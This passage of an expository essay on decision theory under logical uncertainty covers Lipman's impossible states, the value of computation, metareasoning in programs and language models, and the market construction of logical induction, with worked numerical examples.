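Before the remark, he averages over all three rows and gets $21, $20 and $19, so he buys 700 loaves. The remark rules out the third row, and the averages become $21.00, $21.50 and $21.75, so he buys 900.

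The payoffs in the third row are just numbers that make the averages agree with his original order, not predictions about a day with no weather. Lipman's general proof works in much the same way. It takes any numbers that represent the agent's ranking of the acts and assigns the impossible states whatever payoffs are needed to produce those numbers.

### When the representation exists

The distributor's choices fit such a table, but not every agent's will. To state the conditions, Lipman defines when one collection tells an agent at least as much as another. I tells the agent at least as much as I′ if it recognises I as equivalent to I′, or as equivalent to I and I′ together. In the second case, hearing I′ on top of I makes no difference to its choices. Assuming that there are finitely many states and finitely many different rankings, he requires that:

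- For each collection of information, some utility function on acts represents the agent's ranking. (He makes an exception for collections that leave the agent indifferent between all acts.)
- If I tells the agent at least as much as I′, and I′ tells it at least as much as I″, then I tells it at least as much as I″.
- I tells the agent at least as much as I′ exactly when it tells the agent at least as much as each item in I′ by itself.

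The second and third conditions are necessary and sufficient for a suitable S\* to exist. All three are necessary for the agent to maximise expected utility on S\*. They are also sufficient if the items of information include at least one contradiction. An alternative to having a contradiction is a weak form of Savage's assumption that the value of a consequence doesn't depend on the state. When the representation exists, the agent prefers f to g after hearing I, or is indifferent, exactly when

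E[u(h(f)) | S\*(I)] ≥ E[u(h(g)) | S\*(I)]

Here h(f) is the act f with consequences filled in for the impossible states, and E is the expected value given that the true state is in S\*(I). Lipman also requires the consistent states in S(I) to have positive probability. Otherwise the modeller could put all the probability on impossible states, which would make the result almost trivial.

### Reasoning from one premise at a time

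With more specific assumptions about how an agent reasons, we can say more about its impossible states. One of Lipman's examples is an agent who always recognises when one statement implies another but may fail to combine two statements. He proves that we can build all of this agent's impossible states from the consistent ones by taking what several states have in common and joining the results.

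For instance, suppose a woman has a raffle ticket that pays $10 if its number is a multiple of 6. The relevant statements are "even", "odd", "multiple of 3", "not a multiple of 3" and "multiple of 6". There are four consistent states:

- {even, multiple of 3, multiple of 6}
- {even, not a multiple of 3}
- {odd, multiple of 3}
- {odd, not a multiple of 3}

She won't sell the ticket for less than $10 if she hears that the number is a multiple of 6, but she will sell it for $6 if she hears only that it is even and a multiple of 3. The two messages are equivalent, so she has missed an implication. We therefore have to add the state {even, multiple of 3}, in which the number is not a multiple of 6.

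In Lipman's method, we get this state by joining what other states have in common. The two states containing "even" share only that statement, and the two containing "multiple of 3" share only that one. Joining these gives {even, multiple of 3}, which includes everything that follows from either statement alone and nothing that requires combining them. If she values money at its face value and the ticket pays nothing in the impossible state, her price of $6 means she gives that state a credence of 0.4 after hearing that the number is even and a multiple of 3.

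### What taking the $100 reveals

In the box example, the agent may hear the definition of f alone or together with "f(1) = 200". The two descriptions are logically equivalent. If the agent takes the $100 after hearing the definition alone but takes the box after hearing both, it has not recognised the equivalence. We must therefore add a state in which the definition holds but f(1) = 200 does not. The natural interpretation is that the agent thinks the box may be empty.

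We can infer less about the agent's credence from this choice. If it values money at its face value and the box is empty in the impossible state, it must give that state a credence of at least 1/2 to prefer the $100. A much smaller credence would be enough for someone who needs $100 for the rent. Because Lipman puts no restrictions on payoffs in impossible states, a credence of 1/10 and a loss of $1,000 in the impossible state could also explain the choice, since the expected value of the box would then be 0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $80. The choice therefore shows that the agent has left open a possibility in which the box is worth less than $100 to it, but not how likely it thinks this is. Lipman recognises that the payoffs in impossible states need natural restrictions, and leaves finding them to future work.

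Another difficulty arises if the agent can choose between the box and $200 in cash. Most people would prefer the cash, but Lipman's model, like Savage's, treats the two options as the same act, so it cannot represent a strict preference between them. In his conclusion, Lipman suggests replacing these acts with functions that assign consequences to statements, which he thinks could help explain why people prefer simple contracts. A contract that gives a cautious person the same income in every consistent state insures her perfectly if she is logically omniscient, but she may not see it that way if she also considers impossible states.

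### What the theory explains and what it allows

Lipman addressed the regress of deciding how to decide in a 1991 paper, but he avoids it here. The distributor just orders bread, and the modeller uses the table to describe his orders. The distributor doesn't have to imagine a day with no weather or calculate any averages.

For the same reason, the theory can't recommend a choice to the person in front of the blackboard. It uses his choice as an input. Staras (2019), in *The Relationship between Rationality and Reasoning in Rational Choice and Behavioural Economics*, develops a similar complaint by the philosopher John Broome about theories of rationality in general. Knowing that our preferences ought to be transitive, for example, doesn't tell us how to reason our way to transitive preferences. Savage's postulates at least allow a person to discover that his choices conflict, whereas on Lipman's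 theory a distributor who changes his order because of an empty remark hasn't broken any rule.

The theory also rules out little. In his other example, Lipman shows that an agent who recognises every logical equivalence but violates the sure-thing principle can still count as maximising expected utility on an enlarged set of states. The added states may include one in which "it will rain or it won't" is true but neither half of the sentence is. This suggests that the expected-utility formula explains little by itself. Grabiszewski (2016), in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, makes the related point that experiments cannot reveal the states a person has in mind, so when someone's choices seem to refute the theory, we should first check whether they fit it with different states.

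But Lipman's conditions exclude some people, including some that a theory of bounded rationality ought to cover. Suppose someone who knows the definition of √2 is calculating one of its digits, but has time for only half the calculation. She can get from the definition to the halfway result, and if we gave her that result at the start she could get from it to the digit, but she can't get from the definition to the digit. Lipman acknowledges that his second condition excludes this kind of reasoner, and that his third excludes someone who could work out each of two clues from what she knows, but would see what they mean together only if she heard them together.

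The theory is also hard to test conclusively, because Lipman needs the agent's ranking after every consistent collection of information. Once we have told someone that f(1) = 200, we can't easily find out what he would have done after hearing something else.

### Letting agents choose between descriptions

Later theories take up Lipman's suggestion that acts should depend on statements. In *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021), the agent chooses between simple programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise buy Alphabet". The modeller derives both the states and the consequences from the agent's preferences over these programs. Two programs that check the same fact in different words are different options, so an agent may prefer one to the other.

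Blume and colleagues apply this to an experiment on treatments for lung cancer. Some people were told that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the period after the operation and 34 are alive after five years, while for radiation therapy the figures are 100 and 22. Others were given the same information as numbers of deaths, which were 10 and 66 for surgery and 0 and 78 for radiation. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those given survival figures and 44% of those given death figures. In the model, "90 live" and "10 die" are separate statements, and a person has to make the same choice in both cases only if their own theory of the world connects the two. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) attributes such framing effects mainly to differences between the modeller's picture of the world and the agent's.

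Unlike Savage's first postulate, the model doesn't require the agent to be able to compare every pair of options. It can also represent people who miss logical truths. In the 2009 version of *Constructive Decision Theory*, the agent considers only a finite set of statements, and a state may make a statement and its negation both true or both untrue. The main theorems still hold with small changes.

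Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, point out that Lipman studies how agents recognise equivalences but not how they recognise implications that run in only one direction. They infer the implications an agent recognises from her bets. She thinks that A implies B if, for any ticket that pays out when B is true, she sees no extra value in having it also pay out when A is true. As long as her preferences between bets are transitive and she considers every bet at least as good as itself, some set of states fits all the implications she sees. The largest such set contains every state compatible with her bets. If she distinguishes only finitely many bets in this way, there is also a smallest set, containing the states needed to explain them.

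In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, subjects read a description of a politically active woman called Linda. 85% thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. One explanation is that they read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist". Another is that they read "and" as "or". To find out which is right, we can offer a ticket that pays if Linda is "a bank teller and a feminist", and see whether people will pay more for one that also pays if she is "a bank teller". They will only if the first explanation is right.

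Suppose someone who read the sentence in the first way realises that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller. She keeps every state she considered possible, but now regards "Linda is a bank teller" as true in one where she previously regarded it as untrue. If she ruled out that state, she would have to conclude that Linda can't be a feminist bank teller. Hacking's view that a theory of choice can treat proof like observation works well for someone ruling out a wrong digit, but it doesn't seem to cover discoveries of this kind.

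Bets on statements also give a cleaner test for the box. Suppose the agent has a ticket that pays $10 if the box is full. If she would pay even a cent to have it also pay out when the box is empty, she thinks an empty box is possible. For an omniscient agent, "the box is empty" is a contradiction, so the change is worth nothing. We don't have to decide how cautious she is, or what the box is worth to her in an impossible state. Because the tickets depend on statements, a ticket on "the box holds $200" and one on "the 10,000th digit of √2 is not 1" can be worth different amounts to her.

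Neither the ticket nor the $100 shows how much effort it would take the woman to find the digit. Lipman suggests that we could estimate this by changing the options and seeing how the states an agent treats as possible change. Suppose the woman values money at face value and gives an empty box a credence of 1/10. Computing the digit first would raise her average winnings from $180 to $190, as it did for the program that expects many boxes. If all the sums were 1,000 times larger, it would raise them by $10,000. If she treats an empty box as possible at the lower stakes but not at the higher ones, the calculation probably costs her between $10 and $10,000.

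## Treating calculation as something the agent buys

Savage's bettor could spend $80 on computer time to win a $50 prize. The obvious advice is to treat computer time as a purchase, and to pay for it only if it raises the expected value of his bet by more than it costs. The statistician I. J. Good turned this advice into a general standard. He called ordinary maximisation of expected utility Type I rationality. Type II rationality means maximising expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. By this standard, the bettor makes no mistake if he leaves the digit uncomputed because computing it is too expensive.

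By this standard, the man in Savage's book who doesn't bother to think when the prize is a penny, but thinks and changes his mind when it is a dollar, is also reasonable. He breaks one of the postulates, but thinking was worth more to him when the prize was larger.

*Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) surveys evidence that people try to save mental effort. Psychologists blame rules of thumb for many systematic errors, but they also consider them essential, because a rough rule often gives an adequate answer with little effort. If people made all these errors only to avoid a modest effort, larger rewards should remove them. Conlisk reports that incentives and practice reduce errors, though usually only to a limited extent. Some errors save no effort, like those of Simon's subjects who looked for patterns in a random sequence.

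### What the digit is worth

The value of computation is the expected improvement in a choice from calculating further, before subtracting the cost of the calculation. For a woman who values money at face value and gives each possible value of the 10,000th digit of √2 a credence of 1/10, Lipman's box is worth $180. If she computes the digit first, nine times in ten she will find the box is full and take it, as she would have done anyway. One time in ten she will find it is empty and take the $100 instead. Her expected payoff is now 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $100 = $190, so computing the digit is worth $10. A calculation that gives her only part of the answer can't be worth more.

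The figure depends on the cash she can have instead:

| Cash offered | Best she can do without computing | Average if she computes first | Value of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $180 | $185 | $5 |
| $100 | $180 | $190 | $10 |
| $180 | $180 | $198 | $18 |
| $190 | $190 | $199 | $9 |
| $200 | $200 | $200 | $0 |

Computing is worth most when the cash is $180, because she is then indifferent between the cash and the box. Its value falls to zero when the cash is $200, because the box can't hold more than that.

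The agent's attitude to risk matters too. Someone who needs $100 for the rent, and would otherwise take the cash, gains much more from learning the digit. He could then collect $200 nine times in ten and still have his $100 the other time, which raises his average from $100 to $190. If the calculation takes only effort and none of the rent money, he should be willing to do up to $90 worth of work. Taking the cash without calculating looks prudent only if the arithmetic would be very tedious.

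Hacking priced calculation in a similar way in his reply to Savage. His bettor must bet on whether a binary digit is 0 or 1. Guessing has an expected value of 80 cents, and calculating first yields $2.40 before he pays for the calculation. (A bet that wins $2.40 for the right digit and loses 80 cents for the wrong one would give these figures.) The calculation is therefore worth $1.60. If each step costs 25 cents, a six-step calculation costs $1.50 and leaves him 10 cents better off than guessing. A seven-step calculation costs $1.75, so he should guess.

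### Good's theorem

In both examples, calculating would be a good idea if it cost nothing. Good proved a general result of this kind in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should look for more evidence before acting if the probabilities based on their current evidence are already correct. Good answered that free information never lowers expected utility, and raises it if the information might lead to a better choice.

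The idea was older than his paper. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 article by Hosiasson. Savage also proved a version in 1954.

Suppose an observation has several possible results e, and the agent must choose an act a. If she chooses now, she has to use the same act whatever the result would have been. If she observes first, she can choose a different act for each result. Good's proof compares the two:

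max over a of Σ P(e) EU(a | e)  ≤  Σ P(e) × (max over a of EU(a | e))

The left side is the expected utility of the best single act, and the right side is the expected utility of waiting for the result and then choosing. For each result, the best act given that result does at least as well as any act she might have fixed in advance, so the right side can't be smaller. The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the result. For the box and $100 in cash, the left side is $180 and the right side is $190.

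The proof assumes that the observation is free and doesn't change the facts on which her acts depend. It also assumes that she will update by conditionalization, meaning that her credences after learning e will equal her current credences conditional on e, and that she will then maximise expected utility.

### Does the theorem cover calculation?

If the agent is logically omniscient, the theorem holds for calculation but is useless. The agent already assigns probability 1 to the correct digit, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and computing the digit has no value.

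The result becomes useful if we let the agent have credences in what is possible for her, as Hacking did. Computing a digit doesn't change the digit, and the proof doesn't require the states to be logically consistent. It only requires weights that obey the laws of probability, so it applies to computing a digit exactly as it does to looking at a card or reading a barometer.

The assumption about updating is harder to defend. Suppose the woman can take $100 in cash instead of the box, and can first get a free, accurate hint that reveals only whether the digit is odd. By her present credences, learning that it is odd should raise her credence in an empty box from 1/10 to 1/5, so the box would be worth $160 and she should still take it. But suppose she knows that she would panic, raise her credence to 3/5 and take the cash. By her present credences, she would then lose $60 in expectation. The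 digit has a 1/2 chance of being odd, so she should pay up to $30 to avoid hearing the hint.

People can panic about barometers too, but they usually have some idea of what a reading would mean before they take it. In a calculation, working out what an intermediate result means is often most of the work. The man selling crates of eggs may learn that 487 × 8 = 3,896 without a settled view of what that implies for his total. If he has no credences conditional on the result, the theorem doesn't apply to him. It also doesn't cover someone who realises for the first time that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller, since this discovery changes the states in which a statement is true without ruling out any state.

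Uncertainty about the result itself is less of a problem, as when a person does a long sum in her head and ends up only fairly confident of the answer. Good's proof assumes that she learns something for certain, but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to evidence that only shifts her credences. The extension assumes that she follows Richard Jeffrey's rule, which changes her credences in the possible results but not her credences conditional on each result. The woman who panics also breaks this rule.

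Every calculation uses time or other resources. Good's theorem shows that, for an agent who meets its other conditions, the value of computation is never negative before subtracting these resources. She still has to compare that value with the resources the calculation would use.

### Estimating the value before calculating

To make that comparison, she has to know roughly what a calculation is worth before she does it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), worked out how a program could estimate this. Their program keeps a rough estimate of the utility of each act, and further calculation may revise the estimates. Let α be the act that looks best now, and let β be the act that will look best after the calculation. Then

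value of computation = E[U(β) − U(α)]

where U is the revised estimate and E is the expected value, taken before the calculation. If β turns out to be the same act as α, the difference is zero. A calculation that can't change the choice is therefore worth nothing, however interesting its result. Russell and Wefald then subtract the cost of the time the calculation takes. The program runs the calculation with the highest net value, and acts when no calculation has a positive one.

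Working this out exactly could take far longer than solving the original problem, because the program would have to consider every sequence of calculations it might do. Russell and Wefald proposed these shortcuts:

- Compare only single steps of calculation, ignoring longer plans.
- Value each step as if the program had to act immediately afterwards.
- Assume that a step revises the estimate for only one act.

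Suppose a chess program gives its best move a 0.60 chance of winning and the next best a 0.50 chance. Another second spent studying the next best move will change its estimate to either 0.30 or 0.70, with equal probability. Half the time the program will switch moves and gain 0.10, so the extra second of study is worth 0.05 on average. The program should spend it if losing a second on the clock lowers its chance of winning by less than that. A third move has an estimate of 0.10, and another second could raise it to 0.30 at most. That is still below 0.60, so studying the third move is worth nothing. Human players likewise spend their time on the moves that are close rivals.

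The shortcuts can also make a program stop too early. Suppose the woman with the box and $100 in cash doesn't panic this time, and computing the digit takes two steps at $3 each. The first step reveals whether the digit is odd, and the second reveals which digit it is. If the digit is even, the box is certainly full and she takes it. If it is odd, the box is still worth $160, so she takes it anyway. Because the first step by itself can't change her choice, a program that values one step at a time would never start, even though the two steps together are worth $10 and cost at most $6.

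### Choosing a program and paying for its time

Instead of pricing each step, one can price the whole program. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass do this in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2015), where the agent chooses a machine, meaning a program that takes an input and produces an act. Each machine has a complexity on each input, which could be its running time or the memory it uses. The agent's utility depends on the act and also on the complexity, and she picks the machine with the highest expected utility:

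EU(M) = Σ P(s, t) × u(s, M(t), C(M, t))

Here s is the state, t is the input, M(t) is the act that machine M produces, and C(M, t) is the complexity of running M on t. The formula resembles Russell and Subramanian's definition of the best program, except that it penalizes running time separately.

In one of their examples, a person is given a random large odd number and must say whether it is prime. She wins $2 if she is right and pays $1,000 if she is wrong, but she can give up and collect $1. Under standard theory, giving up is irrational because the answer follows from the number. If calculation costs money, she should give up whenever a reliable test would cost her more than a dollar, unless she is confident enough to guess.

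Her credence still matters, because guessing "composite" beats giving up only if her credence that the number is prime is below 1/1,002. Among odd numbers of about 100 digits, roughly 1 in 115 is prime, so she would expect to lose almost $7 by guessing. Primes are rarer among longer numbers: only about 1 in 1,150 odd numbers of about 1,000 digits is prime, so guessing "composite" without any test has an expected value of about $1.13. She should therefore answer when the number is longer, even though the question is harder, and we couldn't work this out from a price for running time without also knowing her credence.

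Charging for calculation can also change how two people play a game. Suppose they play rock, paper, scissors for a dollar, and choosing at random costs slightly more than playing rock. Without that extra cost, each player should choose at random. But against an opponent who chooses at random, always playing rock wins just as much on average and costs less. If neither player chooses at random, one who loses or draws can always do better by switching moves. Halpern and Pass conclude that this game has no equilibrium, meaning that whichever machines the two players choose, at least one player would want to switch to another.

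A simpler approach limits computation instead of penalizing it. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, considers programs that assign credences to a class of mathematical statements. He looks for the program within a fixed computational limit whose credences are closest to the truth on average. Taking this average requires a distribution over the questions likely to come up. If we instead judge each program by its worst case, the best program assigns 1/2 to every statement, unless some program within the limit can solve the problem exactly.

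A fixed limit on computation is easier to work with than a deduction from the agent's payoff for each step, but it ignores the stakes. With a limit of six steps, Hacking's bettor would compute a digit that takes six steps even if the prize were a cent, and wouldn't compute one that takes seven for a million dollars. Someone also has to choose the limit, and a sensible way to do that would be to ask what more computation is worth.

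### Radner's distinction

In *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, the economist Roy Radner (1996) treats the cost of calculating and the uncertainty it removes as different problems. He calls the first "costly rationality". It covers the costs of observing, remembering, communicating and computing, and he thinks an extended version of Savage's theory can handle it in principle. He calls the second "truly bounded rationality", meaning that one doesn't know the implications of everything one knows, and he thinks it goes far beyond Savage's theory.

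Testing artillery shells is a good example of costly rationality. The only full test of a shell is to fire it, which uses it up. The US Army used to fire a fixed number from each batch. The statistician Abraham Wald showed how to decide after each shot whether to accept the batch, reject it or fire another shell. Under certain conditions, this method saves many shells. The tester buys information with each shot, which is consistent with Savage's postulates.

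Routine computation also uses resources, including time. If a manufacturer takes a year to process its sales figures, the production plan based on them will be out of date. More clerks or computers help only up to a point. Radner uses the example of adding a list of numbers. Each addition combines two numbers into one, so a list of 1,024 numbers needs at least ten rounds of addition, however many clerks share the work. A large firm therefore can't use all of its information in every decision.

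Somebody also has to design the rules for all this, which Radner and Jacob Marschak had set out to do in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In the book, an organiser decides who observes what, who tells whom, and how each member should act on what he hears. Even simple versions of the organiser's problem soon became too hard to solve, and Radner concluded that no organiser can design rules that meet Savage's requirements. AT&T's managers, for example, may know a great deal about telecommunications and still be unsure what all of it implies for their strategy over the next five years. Radner suspected that uncertainty about the implications of what one knows matters at least as much in business as uncertainty about events, though he admitted he couldn't justify this scientifically. He knew of no generally accepted theory of how to be rational about it, and cited an early version of Lipman's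 paper on impossible states as a start.

The distinction matters in the box's example because Savage's theory can handle a calculation that costs $5 but treats this one as worth nothing. Every figure in the table of cash offers depends on credences of 1/10, which Savage's theory forbids. An agent who puts a price on thinking therefore still needs a theory of credences in unproved statements, because pricing only helps her decide what to do with those credences once she has them.

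### Deciding how long to think

Working out what a calculation is worth also takes thought. If the agent must account for the effort of thinking, it should ask whether it is worth thinking about whether to think, and so on. This endless regress worried Savage, and it also arises in practice. Radner mentions medical trials in which doctors compare new drugs and must decide after each patient whether to go on testing. The problem is like Wald's, but the best policy is notoriously difficult to work out, so a hospital would also have to decide how much to spend on finding it.

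Hacking replied that at some level the agent can stop calculating what further thought is worth and use a rough figure. Suppose the binary bettor doesn't know whether his calculation will take six steps or seven, and considers them equally likely. On average the calculation will cost $1.625 and improve his bet by $1.60, so he should guess. If he could first find out the number of steps, he would calculate when it was six, gaining 10 cents, and guess when it was seven. Finding out is therefore worth 5 cents on average, so he shouldn't bother if it takes even one 25-cent step. He can see this without an exact estimate, and the most he can lose by using a rough figure is 5 cents.

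Rounding works here because the stakes shrink from $1.60 to 5 cents as he goes up a level, but they don't always shrink. Suppose the only method he knows takes a thousand steps, but a book on the shelf may contain one that takes a single step. Calculating by his own method is hopeless, so thinking about that calculation is worth nothing, but thinking about how to calculate may be worth more than a dollar. Someone who knows no formula for the digits of π has no estimate of the cost of finding one, so he can't round it off.

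### Lipman's construction

Books of this kind appear in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991), which opens with Savage's question about π. Its example is an early version of the box. An agent can choose between $100 and f(1) dollars, where f(1) is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 otherwise. He might try to compute f(1) on a calculator, or replace f with a simpler function close to it, but he may not know whether the calculator can handle the job. He could buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language, but he may not know whether either would help.

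Lipman asks whether a model can include all of these options and all of the agent's uncertainty about them. He builds it up in levels:

1. D₀ contains the actions, such as taking the $100. S₀ contains the states that the agent considers possible when he compares them, some of which may be impossible.
2. D₁ adds every procedure that does some calculations about S₀ and then picks an action. S₁ adds the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, such as how much they cost.
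3. D₂ adds every procedure that can also investigate S₁, and the levels continue in the same way.

The regress ends if the construction reaches a set of options that already includes every way of investigating the uncertainty about those options. Such a set is a fixed point, meaning that repeating the construction leaves it unchanged.

Combining all the finite levels generally does not produce a fixed point. For example, a procedure might do one calculation about S₀, then one about S₁, then one about S₂, and so on without end. No finite level contains this whole procedure, although each of its calculations appears at some finite level. Lipman therefore adds the missing procedures and continues building levels using the transfinite ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity.

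He proves that the construction eventually stops adding new procedures. Any one procedure can produce only a limited number of different histories of results, and he assumes that each calculation can draw on only a limited number of aspects of the agent's uncertainty. Because of these limits, there is a level so high that no single procedure can use calculations from levels arbitrarily close to it. Every procedure available at that level has therefore already appeared at a lower one.

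Each calculation must have a limit, though the limit can be infinite. If a calculation could test for any set of states, there would always be more calculations than states, and the states could never describe all of the agent's uncertainty about the calculations. The finite levels are enough, however, under a few realistic assumptions: each calculation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and the number of steps is limited.

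The modeller, not the agent, works through the levels in order to list the options properly. The agent just has an impression of how good each option is, including "buy the book" and "stop thinking and take the $100", and chooses whichever seems best. Lipman argues that we have to assume this much, because only whim could explain why a person would regard one option as the best available and choose another. So a modeller can consistently assume that a boundedly rational agent uses the optimal procedure, as long as "optimal" means best as the agent perceives it.

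This partly answers Savage, who suspected that allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to a paradox, by showing that the regress doesn't produce one. But the result is of little use to the agent. It doesn't help him form accurate impressions or guarantee that there is a best option, since with infinitely many procedures there may always be a slightly better one. It also makes it hard to say that anyone has thought too little. A man who takes the $100 because he wrongly believes that calculators can't test for primes has chosen his perceived best option, so by the model's standard he has made no mistake. Hacking's rounding is much less rigorous, but it lets the binary bettor see that he has at most 5 cents to lose.

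### Programs that learn when to reason

A third way to handle the regress is to learn from practice how much thinking is worthwhile. Researchers have recently tried this with large language models, programs that generate text and often answer hard questions better if they first write out some reasoning. Each word of reasoning takes computer time, and many questions can be answered without writing any out.

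In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), Nicolò De Sabbata, Theodore Sumers and Thomas Griffiths based a training method on the value of computation. They rewarded a model according to how much its reasoning helped it reach the right answer, minus a penalty for the length of the reasoning. Across three models, this reduced the amount of text generated by 20% to 37% compared with standard methods, without making the answers noticeably worse.

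Jiajie Zhang and colleagues used a cruder incentive to limit calculation in *AdaptThink* (2025). Their model can either reason first or answer immediately, and training rewards correct answers and adds a small bonus for answering immediately. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the bonus is 0.05, the model does best to reason only when doing so raises its chance of being right by more than five percentage points. On three sets of mathematics problems, a small model trained this way gave answers that were 53% shorter on average and was slightly more accurate.

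Training gives each model a habit that takes almost no computation to apply, so neither has to work out the value of reasoning before each question, which would bring the regress back. The habit is only as good as the practice questions, though, and a model that has learned to answer easy-looking questions immediately will do badly on a hard question that looks easy.

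## Learning which calculations to trust

People who train a language model to decide when to reason judge it by its average results. Two theories apply a similar standard to mathematical uncertainty in general. In both, the test is how an agent's credences or choices turn out over a long series of problems, as it learns the answers to the earlier ones, rather than whether its credences about one digit are coherent.

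### Updating on one theorem at a time

The obvious way to learn from finished calculations is to treat each theorem as evidence and conditionalize on it. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues write that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they felt inclined to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture but could not say by how much. The conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

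Conditionalizing on theorems can go badly wrong. Suppose a program can compute a mathematician's credences, and they obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not". She gives a conjecture A a credence of 1/2, and she gives another statement B a credence of 1/2 whether she assumes A is true or false. Then somebody proves "if A, then B". This rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, to which she gave a credence of 1/4, so her credence in A falls to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3.

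That seems sensible, because A turns out to imply something she thought no more likely than a coin toss, but the theorem may have nothing to do with A. If B is itself a theorem whose proof she hasn't seen, then "if A, then B" is provable for any A. Someone who shows her this theorem but withholds the proof of B lowers her credence in A without telling her anything false or relevant to A. A theorem of the form "if A is false, then C" can raise her credence in the same way. Each theorem of the first kind halves her odds on A and each of the second kind doubles them, so two of the first kind take her credence from 1/2 to 1/5, and four of the second kind then take it to 4/5.

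If the axioms neither prove nor refute A, there are always more such theorems. Suppose there were not, so that she eventually gave every consequence of A a credence above 1/2, assuming A. She would then give every statement that A refutes a credence below 1/2, again assuming A. A program could therefore separate the consequences of A from the statements A refutes by computing her credences. A strengthening of Church and Turing's result shows that no program can do this. So there is always another consequence of A that will at least halve her odds on A, and by the same argument always another theorem that will at least double them. Her credence in A can swing back and forth forever, even though everything she learns is true.

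If a conjecture can be settled, her credence in it stops swinging when somebody settles it, but until then she has to act on the credences she has. She could try to allow for how the theorems were selected, as readers do with a newspaper that prints only bad news, but she would then also need credences about which proofs people will find and when.

Garrabrant and colleagues cite a more general obstacle. Sawin and Demski (2013) showed that no computable procedure can produce credences that approach an ideal with three properties: the credences are at least weakly coherent, the credence in a statement that lacks a proof never reaches 1, and the credence in a true generalisation, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", approaches 1 as the examples accumulate. Garrabrant's group gives up the last property. In their theory, the credence in a true generalisation that has no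 proof settles below 1, however many examples confirm it.

### Prices for sentences

"Logical Induction" sets a standard for an entire history of credences rather than prescribing a rule for updating them. It uses an analogy with a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and a credence of 0.6 is a standing offer to buy or sell such shares at 60 cents each. The reasoner posts new prices every day, while a slow deductive process outputs more and more theorems. For example, by day n it might have output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

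A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell, based on prices up to and including that day's. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce its trading rule for day n grows at most polynomially with n.

To say whether a trader is winning, we need to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with worlds. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true. Many plausible worlds are impossible states, which remain on the list only because the theorem that excludes them hasn't appeared yet. A trader exploits the market if the set of values

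{ value of the trader's holdings and cash on day n in world W : all days n, all worlds W plausible on day n }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded amount and can gain without bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has spent $50 by then, the most it could have lost. Each later share still costs 50 cents but is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader's gains have no limit and the reasoner violates the criterion.

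A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, spending $5 in total. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one set of shares pays in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10. If those prices continue, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

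The seller who makes $9 from a bettor with nine tickets on wrong digits of π doesn't exploit the bettor under this definition, because his gain is certain but limited. To exploit the bettor, he would need an efficient method that kept finding mistakes in the bettor's prices for digit after digit.

The mathematician whose credence swings between 1/5 and 4/5 does violate it. A trader can buy one share in A at 20 cents, wait until the price is 80 cents, sell the share and start again. It makes 60 cents each time and never holds more than one share, so its risk stays small while its profit grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader of this kind to prove that a logical inductor's credence in every sentence converges to a limit. They use similar traders to show that these limits are coherent, meaning that every theorem ends up at 1, every refutable sentence at 0, and the rest obey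 the laws of probability.

### Building the market

It isn't obvious that any program can meet the criterion, since it has to withstand infinitely many traders. Garrabrant's group constructs one as follows:

1. List the traders. The list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program hasn't produced valid orders for the day within its limit, it makes no trades. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list, and trader k starts trading on day k.
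2. Cap their budgets. Make a copy of each trader for every whole number of dollars b, and scale down the copy's trades whenever they could put it more than b dollars in the red in some plausible world. Give the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), and add up all the weighted orders. The resulting "trading firm" can never lose more than $2, which is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all the copies.
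3. Set the prices. Search for prices at which the firm's orders for day n would gain it at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The third step requires prices that balance the orders. Suppose one trader buys 10 × (0.60 − p) shares in a sentence when the price is p, and sells if this number is negative. Another follows the same rule with 0.30 in place of 0.60. If the first has a weight of 1/2 and the second a weight of 1/4, the firm's order is

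5 × (0.60 − p) + 2.5 × (0.30 − p)

which is zero when p = 0.50. At that price, the first trader's half-share purchase cancels the second's half-share sale.

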